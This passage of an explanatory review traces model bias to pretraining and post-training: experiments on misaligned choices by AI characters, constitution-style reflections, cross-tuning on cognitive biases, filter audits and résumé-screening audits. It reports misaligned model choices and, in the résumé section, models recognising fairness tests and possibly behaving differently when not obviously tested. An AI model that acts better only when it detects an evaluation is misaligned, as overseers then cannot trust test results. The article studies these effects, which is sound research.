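Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The models still differed afterward. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on the unfiltered text made misaligned choices on 34% of the matched questions, compared with 9% for the model also pretrained on aligned examples.

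The model that had read extra misaligned examples made the most misaligned choices as a base model, but after post-training it made fewer than the unfiltered model, with or without the instruction. A developer who tested only the base models would therefore have misjudged which of these two would be less misaligned after post-training. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, though they did not test this explanation.

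Their post-training was also fairly simple. It left out the reasoning-focused training that leading companies now use, and its safety examples mostly dealt with people misusing a model rather than a model deceiving people. More extensive or better targeted training might have closed the gap.

The aligned examples worked almost as well when they were added late in training. Tice and colleagues added about a tenth as many during the last 1% of the base model's training. After post-training, this model made misaligned choices on 15.2% of questions, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on aligned examples throughout.

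In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that timing mattered much more. They inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of the documents their models read. Each reflection commented on the preceding text in light of a written set of principles, which they call a constitution. Some models read the reflections from the start of pretraining and others only in its final stage, and all then had the same post-training. The larger models had 3 billion parameters and read 500 billion tokens.

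On moral dilemmas that the reflections had not covered, the early version chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the late version, which did no better than an ordinary model. In a smaller model, the early version's advantage was only about 4 points. But the late version was at least as good at resisting users who tried to trick it into giving harmful answers. These results may differ from those of Tice and colleagues because the documents in that study described AI systems making choices much like those in the test. Late training may be enough to teach a specific choice but not the principles behind it.

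The fall in risky choices also depended on post-training, for which Minder and colleagues had written example answers in the same voice as the reflections. When they used the original answers to the same prompts instead, the early reflections no longer gave the model an advantage on the dilemmas. The ordinary model also received the matching answers but improved much less, so the result needed both the early reflections and the matching answers.

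To trace the habit of citing the constitution more directly, Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a given article, then gave the assistant prompts to which that article was relevant. The model with early reflections still cited such articles at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the ordinary model never cited them. They conclude that post-training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they tried only one form of post-training.

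### Exchanging the later training data

Pretraining several models is expensive, so in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used two existing pretrained models. In a method they call cross-tuning, they trained each model on the instruction data, or example questions and answers, that developers had used for the other in the stage after pretraining. They studied cognitive biases such as the framing effect, in which someone prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate.

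Suppose model A, trained on instruction dataset 1, has a framing score of 0.5, and model B, trained on dataset 2, has a score of −0.3. The difference of 0.8 could come from the models or from the data, because both differ. The experimenter therefore also trains A on dataset 2, which gives 0.4, and B on dataset 1, which gives −0.2.

| | Data 1 | Data 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
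| Model B | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.25 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.05 | |

Changing the pretrained model now makes an average difference of 0.7, compared with 0.1 for changing the data. The four cells can also show an interaction between the two. For example, Minder and colleagues' reflections helped with the dilemmas only when the model also received matching post-training.

Itzhak and colleagues used OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's T5-11B. They trained each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 biases. They scored each bias by comparing the model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to one that included an irrelevant detail. To test for anchoring, for example, they first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74% of a budget, then how much it would allocate.

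The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a list and calculated how far apart the lists were. They then grouped the models in different ways and gave each grouping a silhouette score. The score is close to 1 if models are much nearer to members of their own group than to models in other groups, and close to zero if the groups overlap. They repeated the analysis with much longer lists that kept the scores for individual scenarios separate.

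| How the models are grouped | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, separate scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By an algorithm that looks for two natural groups | 0.104 | 0.052 |

Grouping the models by pretrained model separated them better than grouping by instruction data, and at least as well as the algorithm's own groups. But all the silhouette scores were low, meaning that none of the groupings separated the models well. When each bias was represented by a single score, models that shared a pretrained model were on average about 11% closer together than models that did not. Models that shared instruction data were about 4% closer. Pretraining had the larger influence on the pattern of biases, but models that shared a pretrained model still varied a great deal.

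Before instruction training, the base models also showed little of some biases. On one test of whether a conclusion's believability affects how a model judges an argument, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. Training on their original instruction data moved the scores to −0.32 and 0.50. After the instruction data were exchanged, most models built on OLMo still scored below zero and most built on T5 still scored above it. Instruction training brought out the bias, and the pretrained model largely determined its direction.

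This does not prove that the pretraining text was responsible, because OLMo and T5 also differ in design and size, and a two-by-two experiment treats all these differences as one factor. Itzhak and colleagues also used LoRA, a method that uses less computing power by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed. This may have limited how much the new data could change the models. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained in full, which makes LoRA a less likely explanation, but all these models are old by current standards.

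Pretraining can also affect the scores used in post-training. Developers often score an assistant's answers with a reward model, which is itself built on a pretrained language model. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma favour different values, and the differences come from the base models. These differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled the source and amount of preference data.

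### When later training has the larger effect

A small share of later examples can also override a disposition. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a trading world in which a model assigns crews to voyages. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a charter with rules for choosing a crew. Then they gave it 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the charter's choice was later not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In a second version, 164 of the examples (2%) favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

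The two versions still described the charter, and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit, at roughly equal rates. The models that Hofmann and colleagues tested likewise described African Americans favourably when the group was named, but attached negative adjectives to their dialect. Asking an assistant about its attitudes may therefore reveal little about the decisions it will make.

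Baines and colleagues' result does not mean that a few hundred examples would remove a gender stereotype. The charter belonged to a fictional world that appeared in one short stage of training, and the conflicting examples demonstrated exactly the task in the test. A stereotype about nurses appears in many kinds of text, and ordinary post-training contains few examples that contradict it so directly. Other evidence is mixed. Baines and colleagues cite Anthropic researchers who found that effects of this kind can persist through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and OpenAI researchers who found that they tend to disappear during reasoning-focused training.

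Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, a recent open model, at successive stages of training. They asked for stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the worker's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times as high after training on preference pairs, and 3.14 times as high after the final stage. If the base model had written about women half the time, the final model would have done so 76% of the time.

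Post-training made the model write about women more often in every occupation, but the occupations kept much of their stereotyped order. The first increase is partly uncertain because the base model completed the opening of a story, while the later versions followed an instruction to write one. This difference does not affect the further rise from 2.31 to 3.14.

Counting words in the example answers would not have predicted the change. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and most of the 15 occupations appeared more often with men. Gadhia and colleagues do not identify the cause. Their result suggests that simple counts in the data from any stage of training may be a poor guide to a model's bias.

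### What filters remove from the corpus

Developers also change what a model reads outside experiments. They usually start with pages collected from the web and filter out those that look toxic or pornographic. A filter determines which passages are kept (S = 1), so it can create sampling bias within the pretraining text.

Suppose 100 passages mention transgender people, and 40 are personal accounts of health and relationships while 60 are news reports. A filter for words about sex and the body removes 30 of the accounts and three of the reports, so personal accounts fall from 40% of the passages to 15% (10 of 67). Collecting ten times as many web pages doesn't change that share, because the new pages go through the same filter.

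In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four such filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Which group was flagged more often depended on the filter. A list of sexual words that developers had used to filter the text for T5 flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. A list of slurs flagged 3.5% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 5.7% of the others.

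These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they greatly overstate how much of all writing about each group a filter would remove. They are also based on who is mentioned in a sentence, not who wrote it. A filter could remove a transgender writer's own account or someone else's insult, and the two losses would affect a model differently.

Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the filters may do better on ordinary text. Even so, the filters evidently removed many sentences that a human reader would keep.

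Stranisci and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered text, so their audit shows a skew in the corpus but not whether it affects a model. Tice and colleagues' experiment suggests that such a skew could affect a model, since discarding documents about AI changed their model's choices. But Minder and colleagues also trained a model that did not learn from documents a classifier rated harmful, and it did not make better choices on the moral dilemmas.

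### From AI characters to women and Black people

All these models learn by predicting text, which gives some reason to expect that findings about one disposition will apply to another. But Tice and colleagues told each model that it was an AI assistant and tested what such a character would do, and their documents described that character's choices directly. A stereotype about accountants affects how a model describes other people, and it comes from text scattered through passages about names, jobs and families. One per cent of new text was enough to change the AI character, but the experiment doesn't show how much would be needed to change a stereotype.

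The framing effect is even further removed, because it concerns how wording changes a decision and need not involve any group of people. The 32 biases that Itzhak and colleagues measured include stereotyping and favouring one's own group. But their clusters combine all the scores, so the overall pattern could hold even if these two biases followed the instruction data.

For gender, the pronoun experiments are more relevant than either study because they changed text about women and men and then measured a stereotype about them. But they used small or older models and narrow tests, and they don't show whether a balanced corpus would stop a current assistant from inventing younger women.

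None of these experiments changed the text about race that a model was trained on. Hofmann and colleagues suspected that parodies of African American English had made models biased against its speakers. To test this, researchers could pretrain two models on the same corpus, one with the parodies removed and the other with an equal number of randomly chosen passages removed, then repeat the adjective test on both. They would also need to repeat the test after giving both models identical post-training, because the model pretrained on extra stories about misaligned AI was less misaligned after post-training than the model pretrained without them.

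## Language models that screen résumés

An employer can now screen résumés with a general-purpose language model, which is trained very differently from the tool Amazon built for this task and later abandoned. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that a language model can rate candidates from a job description and a few instructions, without any records of past applicants. If an employer uses the model as supplied and it treats women or Black applicants differently, the cause must be the model's pretraining text, its post-training or the way the employer set up the task, rather than the employer's past decisions.

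### Matched applications

Researchers test for this with correspondence audits, which they first used on human employers. They send out applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually a name, and count the callbacks. In a 2004 American experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. With a language model, researchers can submit the same résumé under both kinds of name and repeat this thousands of times.

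*The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021) pooled nearly all the correspondence experiments on hiring published between 2005 and 2020. The table gives its callback ratios as reported in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026). A ratio of 0.68 means Black applicants received 68 callbacks for every 100 that equally qualified white applicants received.

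| Applicants compared | Callback ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 0.68 | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Female and male | 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.07 |
| Disabled and non-disabled | 0.59 | 0.53 to 0.66 |

These are averages over several countries, and other benchmarks are less extreme. According to Wang and colleagues, a review of 24 American experiments found that white applicants received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants, a Black-to-white callback ratio of 0.74. A large experiment on Fortune 500 companies by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) implies a ratio of about 0.91. Any claim that language models discriminate less than people depends partly on which benchmark one uses.

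### A change of direction after 2023

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method of Kline and colleagues to fourteen language models. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real American job postings, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They gave each model one applicant at a time, and it answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. A second test compared men with women.

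GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. Only the applicant with the white name got a yes in 953 of them, and only the applicant with the Black name did in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The table shows this model and six of the later ones. A positive number means the model favoured white applicants or men.

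| Model and year | Said yes in the race test | White minus Black, in points | Men minus women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (could be chance) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (could be chance) | +0.11 (could be chance) |
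| GLM-5.1, 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white applicants. Nine favoured Black applicants, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although two of those results would no longer be significant after a strict correction for testing fourteen models. In the gender test, ten of the twelve later models favoured women and the other two showed no gap.

Gao and colleagues say that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced the gap found among human employers, but it matched only the direction of that gap, not its size. The model accepted about 92% of résumés with white names and 90% of those with Black names, a ratio of 0.98. They note that this gap is larger than the 1.6 points in the Fortune 500 experiment, but percentage points are hard to compare when the model accepts nearly everyone and employers call back only a few applicants. An employer using this model would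 have noticed the bias mainly among rejected applicants, because the model rejected résumés with Black names over a quarter more often than those with white names.

### Audits with other results

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) found that all 22 models tested preferred women. Rozado gave each model a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. He then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and 58.9% when he added a line stating each candidate's gender.

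An and colleagues (2025) had five language models score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 and found that race and gender interacted (VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, 2025). All five models gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, as about 35% of applicants did, a Black man's chance of an interview would be 1.4 percentage points lower than an otherwise identical white man's.

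Two other recent audits found little evidence of bias. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) tested three current models and tried to provoke bias with weaker candidates, looser instructions and language about cultural fit. The effects of race and gender remained very small. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

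The researchers could not rule out a small preference. When the models rated job applicants one at a time from 1 to 5, Black names had an advantage of 0.047 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The researchers also added known gaps to some of the rankings to test their method. It reliably detected the large gaps but not the smallest, so a result of "no gap" means that any gap was too small to detect.

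| Audit | What the model did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Scored one applicant from 1 to 5 | Moderately higher scores for women and, in most models, for minorities |
| An and colleagues | Scored one applicant from 0 to 100 | Higher scores for women, lower ones for Black men in most models |
| Rozado | Chose one of two candidates | Preference for women |
| Gao and colleagues | Said yes or no to one applicant | White people and men favoured in 2023, later no gap or the reverse |
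| *Minimal But Conditional* | Evaluated résumés under several conditions | Very small effects of race and gender |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rated, accepted or ranked applicants | No significant gap after correction |

### Why the audits disagree

The age of the model can't explain all of this, because audits of GPT-3.5 disagree. The model favoured men in Gao and colleagues' test and women in An and colleagues'. Gaebler and colleagues changed the names and pronouns in the real applications of 801 people who wanted to teach in a Texas school district, and found that GPT-3.5 gave moderately higher scores to women and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, but differences between them may not explain the disagreement either. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé audits of the same version, one of which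 found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found none. The change of direction that Gao and colleagues report therefore starts from a model whose direction of bias depends on the test.

Pooling men and women can hide a racial bias. In An and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the penalty for Black men and the bonus for Black women nearly cancel, leaving Black applicants overall only about 0.07 points behind white ones. Gao and colleagues report one racial gap per model, with both sexes combined, so their main result could miss a penalty like this. But the penalty may not be general. Wang and colleagues tested 20 post-trained models and found no statistically significant interaction between race and gender.

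Comparing candidates can also make a tiny preference visible. When the models in Rozado's study rated the same CVs one at a time on a ten-point scale, the advantage for women was negligible. Suppose a model adds 0.1 points to every woman's score and then chooses between a man and a woman. If their scores would otherwise differ by up to one point in either direction, with every difference equally likely, the model picks the woman 55% of the time. If the scores could differ by up to five points, it picks her 51% of the time. Rozado's CVs were closely matched, so even a small bonus would often have decided the choice.

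Forced choices also create effects unrelated to the applicants. Rozado's models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. Because he swapped the names, this did not favour either sex, but it would matter to an employer who lists candidates alphabetically. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. When four applications differed only in names that signalled different races, or only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, their models tied them every time.

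Models can also easily detect such tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models the purpose of a request, 89% of the answers about the identical applications mentioned a test of fairness or bias. They therefore hid the comparison among applications of differing quality, and the share fell to 2%. A model that treats identical applications equally in an obvious test may not do so in ordinary use, although these five models showed no clear racial gap in the disguised test either.

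The wording of the job advert may matter too. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave six small models differently worded adverts for the same job. Non-white candidates scored lower when the advert used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" than when it welcomed under-represented groups. *Minimal But Conditional* also used language about cultural fit and found little effect. This may be because its models were more capable than Kitahara and Yamaguchi's, which had at most 8 billion parameters. Kitahara and Yamaguchi also stated each candidate's race outright, and in a further experiment they identified this label as the main cause of the differences.

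Some audits test a different kind of model. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three systems, which preferred white-associated names 85% of the time and Black-associated names 9% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024). The systems never preferred Black men's names to white men's. The university calls them large language models, but Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the study as an audit of embedding-based retrieval. Such a system turns the résumé and the job advert into lists of numbers and ranks applicants by how similar the lists are. It doesn't answer a question about who is qualified, so training a chatbot to answer such questions fairly would not affect it. The study is therefore weak evidence about how chatbots behaved in 2024 and can't serve as a baseline for the chatbots of 2026.

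### The same models before and after post-training

Wang and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions. This comparison removes many of the differences between audits. They used public labour statistics to create applicants for 177 American occupations. Each model chose between two applicants 70,800 times. Every résumé included a block of text stating the applicant's gender and race, and whether they reported a disability.

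They estimated how much each characteristic affected the choice with the equation

log(P(first chosen) ÷ P(second chosen)) = sum of (weight × difference between the applicants)

If being a woman has a weight of 0.10 and two applicants are otherwise equal, the odds of choosing the woman over the man are e^0.10, or 1.11 to 1, so the model chooses her 52.5% of the time. The table shows the weights for ten post-trained models and their base versions.

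| Characteristic | Base models | Post-trained models | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 396% |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 413% |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 352% |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 326% |
| Grades (one standard deviation) | 0.142 | 0.496 | 249% |
| Technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 235% |
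| General skills (one standard deviation) | 0.074 | 0.304 | 310% |

The base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black applicants and slightly against disabled ones, and post-training did not reverse any of these preferences. Given two otherwise equal applicants, the base models chose the woman 50.6% of the time and the post-trained models 53.2%. The rate for disabled applicants fell from 49.1% to 47.8%.

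The percentages in the last column are large partly because the applicants' characteristics explained almost none of the base models' choices. Suppose a base model picks at random three times out of four, perhaps because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions, and applies its real preferences the rest of the time. All its weights will be about a quarter of what they would be if it always applied those preferences. If post-training only taught it to answer the question, every weight, including those for race and gender, would rise by about 300%.

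It therefore helps to compare the weights with each other. Being a woman was worth 3.3 months of work experience in the base models and 3.8 months in the post-trained models. For Black applicants the figure rose from 2.4 to 2.9 months, while the disability penalty fell from 4.4 months to 2.6. Measured against the other qualifications, the advantages for women and Black applicants also grew, by about 10% to 50%, and the disability penalty shrank. Wang and colleagues' title correctly describes the absolute effects, which are what an applicant would experience. But most of the amplification seems to be a general increase in how much the models respond to the résumé.

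The disability penalty was largest when the résumé gave the least information. In the post-trained models, it was about twice as large for disabled applicants with no work experience, whose résumés also left out their general skills, as for other disabled applicants. Women and Black applicants without experience still had an advantage, but a smaller one.

Wang and colleagues also compared all 20 of their post-trained models with human employers. The models chose Black applicants 9% more often than white ones, whereas employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer callbacks. The models chose disabled applicants 6% less often than non-disabled ones, while employers gave them 41% fewer callbacks. The model and employer figures measure different things, because a model had to choose exactly one of two people, while an employer may call both or neither. The résumés also stated each applicant's race,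 and models in Hofmann and colleagues' tests responded more favorably to stated race than to dialect.

### A second comparison, using names

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested base and post-trained versions of ten models from different developers on choices between two applicants in 76 occupations. They used names to signal race and gender, and graduation year to signal age. Post-training raised the callback rate by about 1.5 percentage points for Black applicants and 1.1 for women, but a few models accounted for most of these increases.

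The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 penalised Black applicants by 7.1 and 6.5 points. After post-training, the gaps were −0.2 and +1.0. These are the clearest examples of post-training removing an inherited penalty, but they are only two of the ten models, and without them the average shift for race was close to zero. For gender, the largest change was in Nemotron Nano 3, whose preference for women grew from 3.3 to 9.8 points.

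The effect on older applicants was more consistent. Post-training lowered their callback rate in eight of the ten models, by 3.6 points on average across all ten. Granite 4 went from no gap to a penalty of 10 points. This looks like a bias that post-training created, though the study's design may have contributed. Moving the graduation date back without changing the rest of the profile can make an older applicant seem less accomplished for their years of experience. *Minimal But Conditional* found that most of an apparent preference for experienced candidates came from the way its résumés were built.

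Bone and colleagues' results support the view that post-training mainly makes models give more weight to qualifications. Measures of how well an applicant matched the job explained 9.3% of the variation in callback rates for the base models and 16.5% for the post-trained models. Race, gender and age together explained 1.5% and 1.6%, respectively.

This hurts weaker applicants, because models that judge qualifications in the same way reject the same people. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of applicants excluded from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, the share was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. An applicant rejected by one human employer may do better with another, but that is less likely if every firm uses similar models.

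*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) examined a different task, measuring how much expertise models attribute to people from different groups. Training on example answers generally raised the scores but did not substantially change how the groups ranked. Like Wang and colleagues' results, this suggests that post-training often builds on the base model's preferences rather than replacing them.

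### How preference labels could reverse an association

In one common method of post-training, developers fit a reward score, r, to preference labels so that the log-odds of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 2 are r₁ − r₂. They then train the model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If this training works perfectly, the result is

new log-odds of answer 1 = old log-odds + (r₁ − r₂) ÷ β

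where a larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour.

Suppose a base model chooses a Black applicant over an equally qualified white one 48% of the time, which is a log-odds of −0.08. Raters compare pairs of equally good answers about such applicants and prefer the one that recommends the Black applicant 55% of the time, which is a reward difference of 0.20. If β is 1, the new log-odds are 0.12, so the modest skew in the labels reverses the inherited one and the model chooses the Black applicant 53% of the time. If β is 0.5, it chooses the Black applicant 58% of the time.

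Label bias can enter a language model through raters' preferences, even when no employer's records were involved. The true target is whether an answer judges the applicants fairly, but the label records whether a rater preferred it. Raters may favour answers that are kind to one group without intending to, perhaps because they like answers that sound considerate. A skew in these preference labels can affect everyone who uses the assistant, whereas an employer's prejudiced ratings affect only the model trained on them.

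Example answers about safety could have a similar effect. A developer might include requests to explain why women make poor engineers, along with answers that reject the premise and defend women's abilities. These examples are meant to teach a model to treat people equally, but if nearly all of them defend women rather than men, the model could instead learn to favour women, which would affect its decisions when a man and a woman apply for the same job. Gaebler and colleagues suggested in 2024 that this kind of training might leave traces of bias that are hard to predict, and VoxDev's article raises the possibility that developers have overcompensated.

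Wang and colleagues examined 110,295 safety examples from the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study whose training data is fully open. Gender appeared in 5.8% of them, race in 5.1% and disability in 4.6%. Examples with arguments for equality were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. This fits the finding that post-training helped women and Black applicants but not disabled applicants.

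It is still only a correlation across three groups in one family of models. Such counts can also mislead, as they did for gender in Gadhia and colleagues' study of Olmo 3. Wang and colleagues measured how much stating an applicant's race, gender or disability shifts Olmo 3's internal state towards choosing that applicant. Post-training raised this measure for women and Black applicants and, in the final layer, lowered it for disabled applicants. But the final layer largely determines the answer, so this result mostly describes the change in behaviour without explaining it.

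The evidence for preference labels is weaker. Bone and colleagues traced the age penalty in Olmo to the stage that uses example answers, which comes before preference training. Researchers could test either explanation by post-training the same base model twice, changing only the safety examples or the preference labels about one group, and then repeating a hiring audit on both versions. None of these studies did so, and Rozado says the origin of the preference for women is an open question.

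### What the change of direction says about pretraining text

If Gao and colleagues' result is right, training on human writing does not by itself determine which group the finished model will favour. All fourteen models learned from large amounts of such writing, yet one favoured white applicants and several favoured Black applicants. An employer also can't assume that an audit of last year's model applies to this year's.

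Gao and colleagues suggest that improvements in post-training moved OpenAI's models from favouring white applicants to favouring Black ones and then to neutrality. The audit does not show that post-training caused the change, because it included no base models, and GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5.4-mini may also differ in their pretraining text, size and design. Itzhak and colleagues' cross-tuning experiment separated the effects of the pretrained model from those of the later training data, but did not test hiring decisions.

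The base models tested by Wang and colleagues and by Bone and colleagues only partly fit this account. If pretraining text had taught models to decide as human employers do, base models should have clearly disfavoured Black applicants. Gemma 3 and Granite 4 did, but on average Wang and colleagues' base models slightly favoured them. One possible reason is that people write about hiring differently from how they hire. Another is that base models answer so erratically that a hiring test can barely detect what they have learned.

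A finished model that favours women may still associate particular jobs with men. The models Rozado tested preferred women in all 70 professions, but the preference was stronger in professions where more women work (correlation 0.48). We would expect this pattern if post-training had added roughly the same bonus for women in every profession, on top of older associations between jobs and sexes. The equation for preference training similarly adds to the log-odds the model had before that training.

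Post-training may also have changed how models respond to names and stated characteristics more than how they respond to other signals, such as dialect. None of these audits compared applications in different dialects, but Kondapally and colleagues found that post-trained models still gave lower ratings to African American English. Most résumés are in standard English, so this might make little difference to an initial screening. It could matter more when an employer gives a model an interview transcript. Gaebler and colleagues gave models such transcripts, changing the names and pronouns but keeping each applicant's way of speaking, so their comparison could not detect a penalty for dialect.

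## How far evidence about one kind of bias carries to another

Audits of résumé screeners can show that a model responds to names, but they rarely show where it learned to do so. Researchers had the same difficulty, to different degrees, in most of the earlier cases. The table compares the cases.

| Case | What was wrong in the data | How people detected it | What repaired it | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
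| Hospital risk score | Cost stood in for need, and Black patients cost less when equally ill | Comparing the health of patients with the same score | A new label, which removed 84% of the excess illness | Leaving out race, adding patients, review by staff |
| Amazon's hiring tool | Unknown: past decisions, too few women, or both | Amazon noticed penalties for words such as "women's" | Nothing, and Amazon abandoned the tool | Making the models neutral to those words |
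| A large firm's hiring records | Few Black and Hispanic people among those hired | Comparing an ordinary model with one that explores | A bonus for unfamiliar applicants | A quota, which lost the model's advantage over recruiters |
| American mortgage scores | Thin credit files for many minority applicants | Checking scores against payments on other loans | More precise scores closed half the approval gap, in a simulation | Equal weight for each group, or separate models |
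| Face analysis | Probably too few darker-skinned women | Error rates by sex and skin type | New versions, for reasons the companies did not fully explain | In face matching, equal numbers from each group |
| Prejudice against African American English | Probably disparaging text, such as parodies | Showing a model the same tweet in two dialects | Nothing so far | Larger models, training on human feedback |
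| Misaligned choices by language models | Text about AI systems may have contributed | Pretraining models on altered text | Adding examples of aligned behaviour | Ordinary post-training, except in part |
| Résumé screening by language models | Unknown mixture of pretraining text and post-training | Submitting one résumé under different names | Gaps shrank or reversed in later models, for unknown reasons | Post-training, which penalised older applicants in several models |

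According to Prospect's *How to make better algorithms*, IBM responded to criticism partly by building a new dataset with images from Bollywood films. This adds a little to the audits' evidence that better data contributed to the improvement in face analysis, though it doesn't rule out other changes.

### Each test misses the other faults

A test designed for one kind of bias can miss another. Suppose an auditor tests the hospital's algorithm with the method that researchers use for résumé screeners. She submits one patient's record twice, first as a Black patient's and then as a white patient's. The two scores are identical because the algorithm doesn't use race. She would therefore miss that the algorithm passed over sick Black patients for healthier white ones.

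The hospital's test wouldn't work on the résumés that ChatGPT invented, because it requires a second measurement of the true target, and the invented applicants have no real ability to measure. Counting the people in a dataset can reveal a shortage of darker-skinned women, but it would have falsely reassured the hospital, since the manufacturer had data on millions of patients.

The remedies aren't interchangeable either. A new label worked for the hospital, but nobody has a better label for a tweet used to pretrain a language model. Adding files doesn't correct a prejudiced employer's labels, although adding pictures can help a face classifier.

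An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A bad cost label in a hospital seems about equally likely whether or not some company's face dataset has too few darker-skinned women. Learning about the label should therefore not change an auditor's opinion of the face dataset unless the two are connected, as they may well be.

### One prejudice, several faults

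The same prejudice may cause more than one kind of bias, as two examples in Suresh and Guttag's framework suggest. They observe that medical data on a condition may cover only patients considered ill enough for further screening, and that the pain medication a doctor prescribes can stand in for a patient's pain. If doctors take women's reports of pain less seriously, they will send fewer women for screening, which is sampling bias, and prescribe less medication to those they do send, which is label bias. People who share this view of women may also write about them as complainers, and a language model trained on that text will learn from it.

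A more radical version of the objection is that the analyst partly invents the separate faults. Tech Policy Press' *Getting beyond minimizing harms of algorithmic systems* asks whether the problem with Amazon's tool was the decision to use that kind of algorithm, the training data, the marginal position of women in the technology industry or the belief that an algorithm can be fair. On this view, people choose where to locate a failure, and that choice decides what they fix.

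The argument from a shared history of discrimination is right about responsibility but less persuasive about repair, because the distinctions between the kinds of bias predict what will happen when someone changes the data. The shared history doesn't predict that a new label alone would remove most of the hospital algorithm's racial gap, and the manufacturer couldn't have used it to work out that the label needed changing rather than the sample or the features.

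### How much one finding should change an estimate

A shared cause does make one kind of bias evidence for another. How much evidence depends on the numbers, so here is an invented example with three statements:

- D: a social cause, such as past discrimination, has affected both an employer's records and the writing that a language model learns from. Its probability is 0.8.
- E: a hiring model trained on the employer's records is biased. The probability is 0.8 if D is true and 0.2 if it is false.
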